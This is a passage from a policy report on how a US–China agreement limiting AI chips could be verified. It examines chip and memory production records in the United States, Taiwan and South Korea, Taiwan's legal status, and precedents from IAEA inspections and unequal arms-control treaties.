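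Intel's Fab 52, also in Arizona, can process roughly twice as many wafers as TSMC's first fab there, according to TrendForce's *Intel Fab 52 Reportedly Rivals TSMC Arizona Phase 1 and 2* (2025). It uses a more advanced process, 18A. ServeTheHome's *Intel Fab 52 in Chandler Arizona is Running 18A* (2025) describes the plant making Intel's own PC and server processors. Intel announced in 2024 that it would also use 18A to make chips for Microsoft and Amazon.

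Intel is the closest American counterpart to SMIC, and the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in it in 2025. Moor Insights & Strategy's *Intel’s Leading-Edge Buildout Showcases What It Takes* describes Intel's expansion in both wafer production and advanced packaging. If Intel both fabricated and packaged an AI chip in the United States, no Taiwanese company would have a record of it.

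Such a chip would probably still need memory made abroad. Micron is American, but it has made its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Asia. In 2025 it announced plans to package HBM in the United States, and SK Hynix has planned a packaging plant in Indiana for 2028. Samsung, which also makes processors for other companies, has been building a fab in Taylor, Texas. In 2025 Tesla agreed to have Samsung make its next AI chip there.

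American companies therefore still depend on Taiwan for most of their dies and nearly all of their advanced packaging, and on South Korean firms for most of their HBM. The new American plants will reduce this dependence slowly. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that the company plans to build 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. TSMC's chief executive expects about 30 percent of the company's most advanced capacity to be in Arizona once the fabs there are complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*.

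### Why foreign records would not reassure Beijing

In principle, this dependence makes the United States look more like an importer, whose chips foreign sellers have already counted. But Beijing would have to accept the count from companies in Taiwan and South Korea, which both rely on American military support. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) places Taiwan and South Korea in a single bloc with the United States when it compares the American and Chinese AI industries. Washington can ask friendly governments what their companies have sold to China, but the companies that make America's AI chips are not based in places friendly to Beijing.

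Sellers' records can also be wrong about the buyer, as TSMC's were when Huawei ordered wafers through another company. Huawei had to deceive TSMC, but an American agency that wanted to place a secret order might ask the company for help.

Foreign suppliers would still make an American secret harder to keep. Each B300 has eight stacks of HBM, so hiding 69,000 B300s would mean keeping about 550,000 stacks out of the memory makers' accounts and the dies out of TSMC's accounts. The deception would work only if managers in at least one other country kept quiet about it or failed to notice it.

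China also has a few sales records of its own. Feith warned the Senate that the transformers, power inverters and optical transceivers in American data centers often come from China. The transceivers carry data between servers, so a large AI cluster needs many of them. If Chinese exporters sold far more than the declared clusters could use, Beijing would have reason to ask where the rest had gone. This evidence would be weak, because a secret program could buy its parts elsewhere. Feith also wants the Commerce Department to use its powers to secure data centers against such equipment.

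### How the treaty's standard changes the result

Whether the United States or China is harder to certify depends on how a treaty defines an acceptable number of hidden chips. The limit could be the same number for both countries or a percentage of each country's production. The table applies both standards to the Institute for Progress's figures for 2026, using its high estimate for Huawei.

| Standard | Hidden B300-equivalents allowed in the US | Hidden B300-equivalents allowed in China | Largest counting error allowed, US | Largest counting error allowed, China |
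|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 10,000 hidden chips | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.15% | 6% |
| No more than 1% of the year's production | 69,000 | 1,600 | 1% | 1% |

Under the fixed number, inspectors would have to count American chips about 40 times as precisely as Chinese ones. An accounting system precise enough for Huawei could miss several times the permitted number of chips in the United States. If Huawei made about 390,000 B300-equivalents, as Epoch AI's higher estimate implies, the American count would still have to be about 18 times as precise. However, 1 percent of American production would then be less than a fifth of Huawei's output.

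Under the percentage, the two counts would need the same precision, but the count of China's chips would be harder. Inspectors would have to rule out a hidden stock equal to about 8,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, and published estimates of Huawei's output differ by far more than that. Smuggling would make the count harder still. The Institute for Progress calculates that if smugglers diverted the same share of American chips as in 2024, about 276,000 B300-equivalents would reach China in 2026, which is more than its high estimate for Huawei.

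The better standard depends on the treaty's purpose. If the aim is to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, a fixed number makes more sense, because 50,000 hidden chips are equally dangerous in either country. A percentage might suit a treaty meant to preserve the existing balance, but it would put China at a disadvantage, because the United States could hide chips equal to 43 percent of Huawei's annual output, while China could hide chips equal to about 0.02 percent of American production.

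The 6.89 million also includes chips that never reach American buyers. The Institute for Progress assumes that buyers in partner countries get a quarter, about 1.7 million. If a treaty counted only the remaining 5.2 million, a 1 percent error would be about 52,000 chips. But American companies can also rent computing power abroad, just as Chinese companies do. If the partner countries stayed outside the agreement, Beijing would have to worry about chips equivalent to ten times Huawei's annual output in places its inspectors could not enter.

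### What Beijing could learn from public sources

American companies publish a great deal of information that would help Chinese analysts. The Institute for Progress built its whole estimate from this kind of information. It began with a projection of Nvidia's revenue from data center processors, $154.7 billion for the financial year ending in January 2026. It assumed an average price of $45,796 for the Blackwell chips that made up most of the sales, which gave 2.31 million B300-equivalents for 2025. It then assumed that the stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, which implied 4.34 million more. Nvidia was using 63 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, so the institute divided by 0.63 to include the other American designers.

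This method is reasonable for comparing two industries but much too rough to find hidden chips. An error of $460 in the average price would change the estimated number of Blackwells by 1 percent. If Nvidia's share of CoWoS were 60 percent instead of 63, the American total would rise by about 340,000, more than twice the high estimate for Huawei.

More than a third of the total also depends entirely on that share, because Google and Amazon mostly rent out their AI chips instead of selling them and so have no chip sales to report. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives some idea of the difference this makes. Its high estimate is 1.7 times its low one for Nvidia's A800 in the last quarter of 2022, and 2.5 times for Google's TPU v4i in the following quarter.

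Other public evidence can correct what officials and companies say. At the ceremony for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab on December 4, 2026, President Trump put the company's investment at $365 billion. TSMC told Reuters the figure was $265 billion, and GeekRadar published the correction the next day. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American advocacy group, photographed 35 gas turbines at the Memphis data center of the AI company xAI, which had applied for permits for 15. Chinese analysts could read the group's findings without inspections or espionage.

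Court cases reveal transactions that companies would rather keep private. Feith describes a March 2026 federal indictment accusing a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of a $2.5 billion scheme to move restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. An honest American declaration could omit hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, and Beijing might treat the gap as evidence of cheating unless it knew how many had reached China.

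### Secrets and limits on access

Public sources are least useful for checking the US programs that would worry Beijing most. The Institute for Progress cites a price of about $53,000 for a B300, so 69,000 of them would cost about $3.7 billion, less than 3 percent of the Nvidia revenue in the institute's estimate. Nvidia's accounts could include a sale of this size without showing who had the chips. The US government publishes the total of its national intelligence budget, which was more than $70 billion in 2024, but very little about how it spends the money.

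The United States has kept large projects secret before. The Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before acknowledging it in 1988. A data center would be harder to hide in some ways, because it needs a power supply and regular deliveries of parts. But the government could put one on a military base, where local reporters and environmental groups have no access.

Chinese inspectors would not automatically have access either. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar clause in a law on AI chips would let Washington keep inspectors out of the buildings that Beijing most wanted to see. American export rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, so Chinese inspectors inside TSMC's Arizona plant would need a license or an exemption.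 Congress could change these rules, but a treaty would have to require Congress to do so.

American openness therefore gives Beijing a good idea of the size of the US commercial industry and a reasonable chance of hearing about a careless violation, but it does much less to rule out a deliberate one. Chinese companies reveal less, but China's total computing power is small enough that Washington could rule out a very large hidden stock even with a fairly imprecise count.

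### What Chinese scientists and officials have asked for

Some prominent Chinese scientists support work on verification. In September 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers in signing a statement in Venice calling for verification methods that protect secrets. The signatories suggested that states might eventually use these methods to check each other's declarations of large training runs. Such checks would help with declared data centers but would not reveal chips that a government had left out of its declarations.

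The Chinese government has a longer record on inspections for biological weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they would endanger national security and confidential business information. China has since called for new negotiations, and in 2022 its foreign ministry accused the United States of being the only country to block them. This suggests that the Chinese government sees some value in inspecting American facilities. It is weaker evidence that China would accept equally intrusive inspections at home, because China risks little by supporting a protocol that the United States is expected to refuse.

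China has declined to join the United States and Russia in nuclear arms reductions, arguing that the countries with by far the largest arsenals should cut first. If Beijing reasoned the same way about chips, it would ask for a fixed limit on hidden stocks and for the heaviest inspections where there are the most chips. Washington would have reason to prefer a percentage limit, which would allow it more than forty times as many unexplained chips as China.

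## What Taiwan and South Korea could supply or refuse

Most of the world's AI chips are made outside the United States and China. TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced dies, mainly in Taiwan, and two South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A US–China treaty could not by itself require inspections of these plants, because a treaty binds only the governments that consent to it. Taiwan and South Korea would have to agree separately to hand over records, admit inspectors or stop supplying a government that cheated.

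### What TSMC's records could prove

TSMC knows how many wafers it processed for each customer, how many dies worked and how many finished packages it shipped. With those figures, inspectors could calculate the yield of Nvidia's dies instead of guessing it, as they would have to do for dies made at SMIC.

The records would be most useful for checking the American companies that design the chips. If TSMC had packaged 7 million chips for them in a year but their own sales records covered only 6.9 million, Beijing would know that 100,000 were missing, even if Washington had told Nvidia to leave a secret order out of its books. If Nvidia had instead recorded a sale of 100,000 chips to an obscure cloud company, the totals would match, and TSMC could not say who ended up with them. Taiwanese server manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta could supply some of that information, since they know where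 they delivered the machines.

TSMC could tell inspectors much less about China than about the United States. It could report exactly how many dies it made for the company that was secretly buying for Huawei, which would establish one part of China's opening stock, but it has no record of what SMIC made. Taiwan is therefore better placed to help China verify the United States than to help the United States, its protector, verify China.

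### Taiwan's interest in keeping its fabs

Taiwanese law partly determines how long Taiwan's records remain this valuable. The "N-1" rule requires TSMC's foreign plants to stay at least one process generation behind its newest in Taiwan. Heise's *Now official* reports that the premier confirmed the law was essentially about TSMC. In December 2025 the government was considering a stricter "N-2" version, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Taiwan Considers Tighter Export Rules for Advanced Chip Manufacturing* (2025). Tom's Hardware calculated that this could keep foreign plants two or four years behind, depending on how one counts generations.

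Neither rule would stop TSMC from making B300 dies in Arizona, because their 4-nanometer process is already old enough. The stricter rule would affect Nvidia's next chips, which use a 3-nanometer process. TSMC could not make those in Arizona until it had moved beyond its 2-nanometer process at home, so for some time they would all have a Taiwanese production record.

Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* connects these rules to the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips protects the island, by making an attack more damaging to China and giving the United States a reason to resist one. The government did not adopt the rules to help arms inspectors. J.W. Kuo, then economics minister, promised legislators that TSMC's "core technology will stay in Taiwan," according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese law prevents TSMC from producing 2nm chips overseas*.

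An AI agreement could strengthen or weaken the protection Taiwan gets from its chip fabs. If the United States and China relied on Taiwan's records, both would have a new reason to want its fabs intact and its government cooperative. But a cap on the world's output of AI chips would make those fabs less important. Taipei might also fear that Washington would make concessions over Taiwan to get Beijing's signature.

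### Taiwan's legal status

Taiwan probably could not sign the agreement. In 1971 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 2758, which gave China's seat to the government in Beijing and expelled Taiwan's representatives. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues in *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025) that the UN accepts only representatives of sovereign states and that Taiwan, as part of China, has no right to send any. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Taiwan's foreign ministry replied that only the island's elected government can represent its people.

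If Taiwan could not join, any treaty that rewards membership would run into trouble. Under the draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, members could sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment only to other members. According to the draft's notes, one incentive to join is being able to make chips without a "protective response" from other states. Read literally, the draft would stop TSMC from buying more machines from ASML, and other countries might treat its fabs as a threat. In the similar draft by Scher and colleagues, even membership would not fully protect TSMC, since China could veto its equipment purchases.

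If Taiwan is Chinese territory, as Beijing claims, then China already hosts most of the world's advanced chip production and would have to declare plants that its officials cannot enter. Taipei and Washington would reject such a declaration. The negotiators would need an arrangement that covered Taiwan's fabs without settling whether Taiwan is part of China. Nuclear inspectors have worked in Taiwan under a similar arrangement for more than fifty years.

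### Nuclear inspections in Taiwan

The United States began supplying Taiwan with civil nuclear technology under a 1955 agreement, and at first carried out its own inspections. In 1964 the two governments transferred the inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. The three parties signed a replacement agreement on December 6, 1971, six weeks after the UN vote. It is still in force, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/158.

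Under the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), the IAEA keeps an inventory of the nuclear material, equipment and facilities that the United States has supplied to Taiwan, and adds any plutonium or other fissile material that Taiwan produces with them. Taiwan promises not to use anything on the inventory for military purposes. While an item is listed, Washington suspends its own right to inspect it. If the IAEA finds that it can no longer apply safeguards to an item, it may give Washington what it knows about the item so that Washington can enforce its rights. Any party may leave with six months' notice, but inspections of the fissile material already produced continue.

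Taiwan left the IAEA in 1971, but the inspections continued. In 1998 it also accepted the broader inspections of the IAEA's Additional Protocol through an exchange of letters, according to *IAEA*, a page by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. It has kept a nuclear liaison officer at its unofficial office in Austria since 1995. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) addresses Taiwan's status in a footnote that refers to "Taiwan, China" and describes relations with its authorities as "non-governmental." The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and adds Taiwan in a footnote. Beijing has been a member of the IAEA since 1984 and has tolerated this arrangement.

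The United States uses a similar arrangement. Its current nuclear agreement with Taiwan, in force since June 2014, is formally between two unofficial offices, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. Obama (2014) explained in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* that Taiwan's status prevents it from formally joining nonproliferation treaties, but that it had voluntarily committed to their terms.

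Inspectors have therefore had access to Taiwan without diplomatic recognition, but access alone did not prevent secret nuclear work. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) uses declassified records to show that Washington confronted Taipei over such work in 1976, 1977 and 1978. In January 1977 an American team and an IAEA inspector found suspicious activity at a research institute. Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to conceal an exit port in a reactor's fuel pond, through which someone could have removed spent fuel to extract plutonium. Each time, Taiwan promised to stop. In 1988 the institute's deputy director disappeared with his family, which Burr treats as evidence that the CIA had recruited agents there. American officials then found a shielded laboratory that violated Taiwan's earlier promises, and Washington made Taiwan dismantle it.

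Inspectors, spies and American pressure all contributed in this case. Burr's *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (2007) attributes the success largely to Taiwan's dependence on the United States for security. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate."

### How far the precedent carries over to chips

Parts of the nuclear agreement would suit chip factories well. Washington could ask for inspections because it had supplied the reactor fuel and equipment, and American companies now supply many of TSMC's machines. An inventory could list those machines and everything TSMC made with them. Under INFCIRC/158, the IAEA's calculation of how much fissile material Taiwan has produced stands until the parties agree on a figure. A similar rule for fabs would let inspectors use their own estimate of yield while they disputed it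 with the company.

The politics of Taiwan's nuclear inspections would be harder to copy. Washington wanted to know the truth about Taiwan's reactors, so its influence over Taipei made the inspections more effective. If inspectors went to TSMC to find out whether the United States had hidden any chips, that same influence would give Beijing a reason to doubt their findings, because an American government that could make Taiwan close a reactor might also be able to make it hide sales records.

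Beijing also had no say in the nuclear agreement, which was already twelve years old when China joined the IAEA. Tolerating an existing arrangement is easier than approving a new one. For an AI agreement, China would have to accept in advance that a treaty body could deal with officials in Taipei, and Taipei would have to accept a name like "Taiwan, China." Both have made such concessions before for inspections that served their interests, so the status problem looks solvable, but only if Beijing wants Taiwan's records enough to help solve it.

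### What South Korea's memory makers could reveal

South Korea is a UN member and could sign a treaty in the ordinary way. It matters because two of its companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold most of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 percent and the American company Micron 18 percent, according to rounded figures reported by SamMobile (2026). Samsung's share had been 15 percent a year earlier.

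Inspectors could check TSMC's count of American chips against memory makers' sales, but South Korean records alone would not be enough. Beijing would also have to see the records of Micron, an American company. If Micron supplied 18 percent of the memory for the 6.89 million B300-equivalents in the Institute for Progress's forecast, that would be enough for 1.2 million B300s, nearly eight times the institute's high estimate for Huawei's annual output.

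Samsung and SK Hynix could use their records to show how much HBM they sold to Chinese buyers and their distributors before the American controls of December 2024, which would put a firm limit on Huawei's stockpile. They could show much less about later smuggling, because the companies that smuggled the memory did not buy it directly from the manufacturers.

This evidence is quickly losing value. Epoch AI estimates that chips with foreign memory account for about three quarters of the computing power of the HBM-equipped chips Huawei is making in 2026. If smuggling continued at its 2026 level after Huawei's stockpile ran out, and Chinese HBM production grew as Epoch AI projects, the foreign share would be about 4 percent in 2028. CXMT's share of the world market for DRAM, the broad category that includes HBM, rose from 4 to 10 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to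 Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

South Korean records would keep providing information about American chips throughout this period. An agreement that relied on them could start out fairly balanced but within two years reveal far more about the United States than about China.

### South Korean factories in China

Both South Korean companies also have large plants in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes ordinary DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. Both companies make their HBM elsewhere, so these plants matter more as a way for the United States and China to put pressure on Seoul than as a source of AI chips.

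Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China use American equipment, and the companies need Washington's permission to bring in more. In 2025, the US government announced that it would withdraw their standing waivers, along with TSMC's waiver for its plant in Nanjing. Fortune (2025) took this as a sign of how much control Washington has even over plants that non-American companies run outside the United States. The government later approved Samsung and SK Hynix to supply their plants during 2026. Because these approvals last only a year, a company that gave Beijing embarrassing evidence about American chips would have reason to worry that its next approval would be refused.

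China can apply pressure too. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defense system, China restricted tourism and closed many of the South Korean retailer Lotte's stores. In October 2025 it imposed sanctions on five American subsidiaries of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, then suspended them the next month. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in critical raw materials, including the magnets and batteries that electronics manufacturers need. Seoul would therefore be reluctant to give evidence against either power. It would find this easier if both Washington and Beijing asked it to, which would rarely happen except under an agreement they both wanted.

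SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi could be useful for testing inspection methods. Beijing controls access to the plant, but the company's headquarters in South Korea can keep its own production data. Inspectors could count wafers and chips in Wuxi and compare the results with that data to learn how accurate such counts are before trying them at CXMT.

### Inspecting, trusting or auditing

Taiwan and South Korea could also hide chips of their own. Samsung can make processor dies, produce HBM and package the two together, so one South Korean company could hold every record of a finished AI chip. TSMC would need to buy only the memory from another company. The negotiators would have to decide whether to inspect these plants as strictly as China's, trust them because Taiwan and South Korea are US partners, or ask the companies to disclose their records.

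Trusting Taiwan and South Korea would suit Washington, but Beijing would almost certainly refuse to. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in June 2025 (TechInsights, *Taiwan's Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC*, 2025), so Beijing has no reason to regard it as neutral. Beijing would also worry about chips inside the two economies. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 processors to South Korea's government and companies. If South Korea stayed outside the agreement, nobody would be checking what those processors were used for.

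Friendly governments also break rules. South Korea accepted the IAEA's broader inspections in February 2004, and six months later it admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium in 2000. They enriched far too little for a weapon, but South Korea admitted this only because stricter inspections were about to make it harder to hide.

Beijing could present full inspections as fair because they would treat everyone alike. But South Korea would have good commercial and security reasons to keep Chinese inspectors out. SK Hynix's HBM yields are far higher than CXMT's, and inspectors who watched SK Hynix's production lines might learn how to close that gap. Taiwan would have an even stronger objection, since Chinese officials touring its fabs could look like Beijing exercising authority over the island. Inspectors from other countries would reduce both problems, as they have in Taiwan's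 nuclear plants.

An audit of the companies' books is the most likely compromise. A treaty body could collect shipment figures from TSMC, the server manufacturers and the memory makers, compare them, and send inspectors to count packages at the factory gate on random days. It would not need to see how the chips were made. Beijing would still rely on companies in places that depend on American protection, but it could check their figures against each other. Washington would probably complain that Chinese companies were not sharing comparable records, and would ask for the same audit at SMIC and CXMT. In China, however, Beijing controls all the companies whose figures inspectors would compare.

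Taiwan and South Korea could also help enforce an agreement by refusing to sell to a government that broke it. This threat would have little effect on China now, because export controls already deny it the best chips and HBM. The threat would work against China only if the agreement first restored some of those sales, so that China had something to lose. The threat is hardly believable against the United States, since neither Taiwan nor South Korea is likely to stop selling to the country that defends it.

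## What unequal arms-control agreements show

Governments have signed arms-control agreements that let one side keep more weapons or opened one side to more inspection, and some of these lasted for decades. Five cases help test whether unequal verification must prevent or destroy an agreement.

| Case | Design | Inequality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Limits on battleship tonnage, with no inspections | Japan could keep three-fifths as much as the United States or Britain | Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave |
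| Test-ban talks, 1963 | On-site inspections of suspicious tremors | Equal quotas, but the Soviet Union had more secrets to protect | A ban on every kind of test except underground ones |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Most members give up nuclear weapons and accept full inspections | Five members keep their weapons and choose which plants to open | 191 members, but four nuclear-armed states are outside or have left |
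| SALT I, 1972 | A freeze on missile launchers, with satellites as the only check | The Soviet Union could keep more launchers | Both sides broadly kept to it, then negotiated equal limits |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | A ban on one class of missile, with inspectors at factory gates | The Soviet Union had to destroy over twice as many missiles | The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |

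### Why most states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the most openly unequal of the five agreements. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. Every other member must forgo them and let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material, while the five weapon states accept inspections only at plants they volunteer.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gained access to nuclear power, medical isotopes and other peaceful uses of the technology in exchange for forgoing nuclear weapons. They also gained some assurance that their neighbors would not build a bomb, and many of them worried more about a neighbor's bomb than about the American or Soviet arsenal. The weapon states promised to pursue disarmament.

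Countries with nuclear industries still feared that inspections would put them at a commercial disadvantage. To ease this fear, the weapon states offered to let the IAEA inspect their own commercial plants. Baker writes that this offer was reportedly critical to the negotiations. The inspections were meant to share the burden, and they proved very little, since a country allowed to have bombs has no need to divert fuel from a power station.

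The resentment that followed has mostly been about disarmament. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five weapon states, despite their other quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments on their arsenals from the conference's draft statement. Ireland complained on behalf of six countries that the weapon states were too inflexible. The conference ended without agreement, as the previous two had, but unequal inspections were not the immediate cause of any of the three failures. In 2026 the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran. In 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied, and in 2015 the United States blocked a proposal about the Middle East.

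Unequal treatment has done more harm to efforts to strengthen inspections. When the IAEA asked for wider powers in the 1990s, each member state could decide whether to accept them, and many never did. Brazil has long argued that it should not take on further obligations while the nuclear-weapon states neglect theirs.

The NPT is good evidence that weaker states will accept unequal inspections if they get something in return. It is much weaker evidence that rivals will, because the weapon states do not use it to verify each other's arsenals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) relays an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that even this treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Washington and Beijing have not reached a comparable understanding about AI.

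### What countries that import chips might object to

An AI agreement could create a similar division between countries that make AI chips and countries that buy them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict non-participating states' access to the most advanced chips. If inspectors relied mainly on trade records, they could follow most of the chips sold to India but would miss those that SMIC made for Huawei. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists local manufacture as a way to evade customs checks. Importers could fairly complain that they were watched most closely because they had no fabs.

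India would probably be among the first to object. It never joined the NPT, which it considers discriminatory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* describes a similar concern in New Delhi today, that others are using new technologies to preserve the current order and hold back rising powers. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains more broadly that most of the world has little say in how companies and governments build, test and govern AI. Some governments may also want the technology more than they fear it. According to The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026), developing countries hope AI will let them skip whole stages of technological development.

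Importers might still accept the checks to get chips. Foreign buyers of American weapons already accept similar checks under Blue Lantern, a State Department program in which officials check how buyers use some of the equipment after delivery. Wasil and colleagues cite it as a model for tracking AI hardware. The United States has no duty to accept the same checks from its customers.

But threatening to cut off supplies can backfire. In 1976 Washington refused to deliver fuel for a South African research reactor that was under IAEA inspection. South Africa then made the fuel itself, in the same plant that enriched uranium for its nuclear weapons. Stumpf (1995), who ran the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, argued that the United States lost what little influence it had over the program because of the cut-off. He had an interest in blaming Washington, but the practical effect is clear enough.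 Few chip importers could respond to a cut-off by building an advanced fab, although China has.

Importers would also have some bargaining power, because more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies is in data centers abroad, and a US–China agreement would have a large gap if the host countries refused to take part. The easiest concession for the US and China to make would be the one the nuclear-weapon states made under the NPT, which was to accept the same inspectors at home. It would be more useful here than under the NPT, since each government would want inspectors in the other's fabs anyway.

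Equal rules would not remove every objection. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict American and Chinese AI development too, but it would also commit members to help prevent forbidden development in countries that had not joined. Importers might also worry that registering their data centers' locations could expose them to attack. At the 2026 conference, Iran and others protested that the United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards.

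### How nuclear inspectors came to search for secret facilities

The IAEA's early inspectors could check whether material was missing from declared plants but had very little authority to look for undeclared ones, a weakness that would be just as serious for chips. Baker finds that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under these inspections without the IAEA noticing. Iraq did some of this work in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. The IAEA discovered how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

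The negotiators who designed those inspections assumed that few countries could build a complete nuclear fuel industry alone, and that intelligence agencies would report any that tried. The case for monitoring chip production depends on similar assumptions about secret fabs. These assumptions are more plausible for fabs, which need far more specialized equipment. But the nuclear assumptions also seemed reasonable at first, and became less so as the technology spread.

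Iraq's program persuaded governments to strengthen the system. Under agreements called Additional Protocols, countries also have to report activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing, and inspectors can ask to visit almost any location. The equivalent for chips would be to declare both fabs and the factories that make lithography machines. Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger system. But Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons program while a protocol applied, and inspectors found undeclared nuclear activity there. One case is too few to estimate how often inspectors would detect a secret program, and the public would not know about any that stayed secret.

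The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the theft or diversion of the most sensitive material from declared plants. It has no comparable process for secret plants and relies heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find them. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with both types of agreement had undeclared nuclear material or activities. Governments have kept the NPT going for decades even though the IAEA has not ruled out undeclared material or activities in a large share of the treaty's members.

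### Reconstructing what a country has produced

South Africa is the closest test of whether outsiders can verify how much a country has produced in the past. It built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Inspectors then had to decide whether it had declared all the highly enriched uranium its pilot plant had made since 1978.

According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), inspectors compared the enrichment plant's accounts with its operating logs, transfers to other plants and electricity use, and analyzed samples of its products. The logs were consistent with declared production, but the uranium going into the plant did not match the uranium coming out. The likely explanation was poor measurement of depleted uranium, a low-value by-product. According to Stumpf, more than 270 cylinders of it together contained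 far more fissile uranium-235 than the weapons-grade product did, so a small measurement error could conceal the loss of a bomb's worth or make that much appear to be missing. Chip inspectors could have the same problem with rejected dies if a fab kept poor records of the ones it discarded.

The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded from further visits and many thousands of records that the plant could have made about as much as South Africa declared. The check took 21 months and was well under way by March 1993, when South Africa first revealed that it had built weapons.

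Cochran estimated in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1993) that South Africa had enough material for 12 simple bombs, plus an unexplained difference worth about two more. Governments accepted that much doubt from a country that was disarming and had invited inspectors to go anywhere "within reason", but they would probably accept much less from a rival.

The inspectors were also lucky that many records survived from the mid-1970s, because their agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years. South Africa opened its production records but withheld some import records to protect the identity of its foreign suppliers. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the argument about domestic fabs.

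North Korea's case shows that detecting a producer's false history may not settle the matter if the producer doesn't cooperate. Inspectors compared its first declaration with their own findings and concluded that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Years of diplomacy failed to resolve the dispute, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

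Even an honest producer may be unable to account for all the material it has made. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) reports that the government produced or acquired 111.7 metric tons of plutonium and could not account for 2.4 tons. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so 2.4 tons would be enough for about 300. Most of the missing plutonium probably went into waste that the plants measured badly before 1970. The gap was 2.8 tons in the department's 1996 report and shrank when workers recovered plutonium while closing old facilities.

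The missing plutonium is about 2 percent of the total. If the United States lost track of the same share of the 6.89 million B300-equivalents in the Institute for Progress's forecast for 2026, nearly 150,000 would be missing, almost as many as the institute's high estimate of Huawei's output. Chips should be much easier to count because they have serial numbers, whereas plutonium can stick to the inside of pipes. But the missing plutonium could give Beijing a fair reason not to trust American records completely, and Washington could hardly treat every gap in Chinese records as proof of cheating.

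### Rivals that accepted unequal limits

The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan accepted the lower figure partly because it could not have afforded to outbuild the United States. The United States and Britain also promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

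The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* (2026) treats the naval treaty as a warning. When Japan withdrew, the other parties had spent years planning their navies around limits that Japan no longer respected. The paper also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union violated by secretly building a huge weapons program. It concludes that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing, because countries that comply would give an advantage to those that defect.

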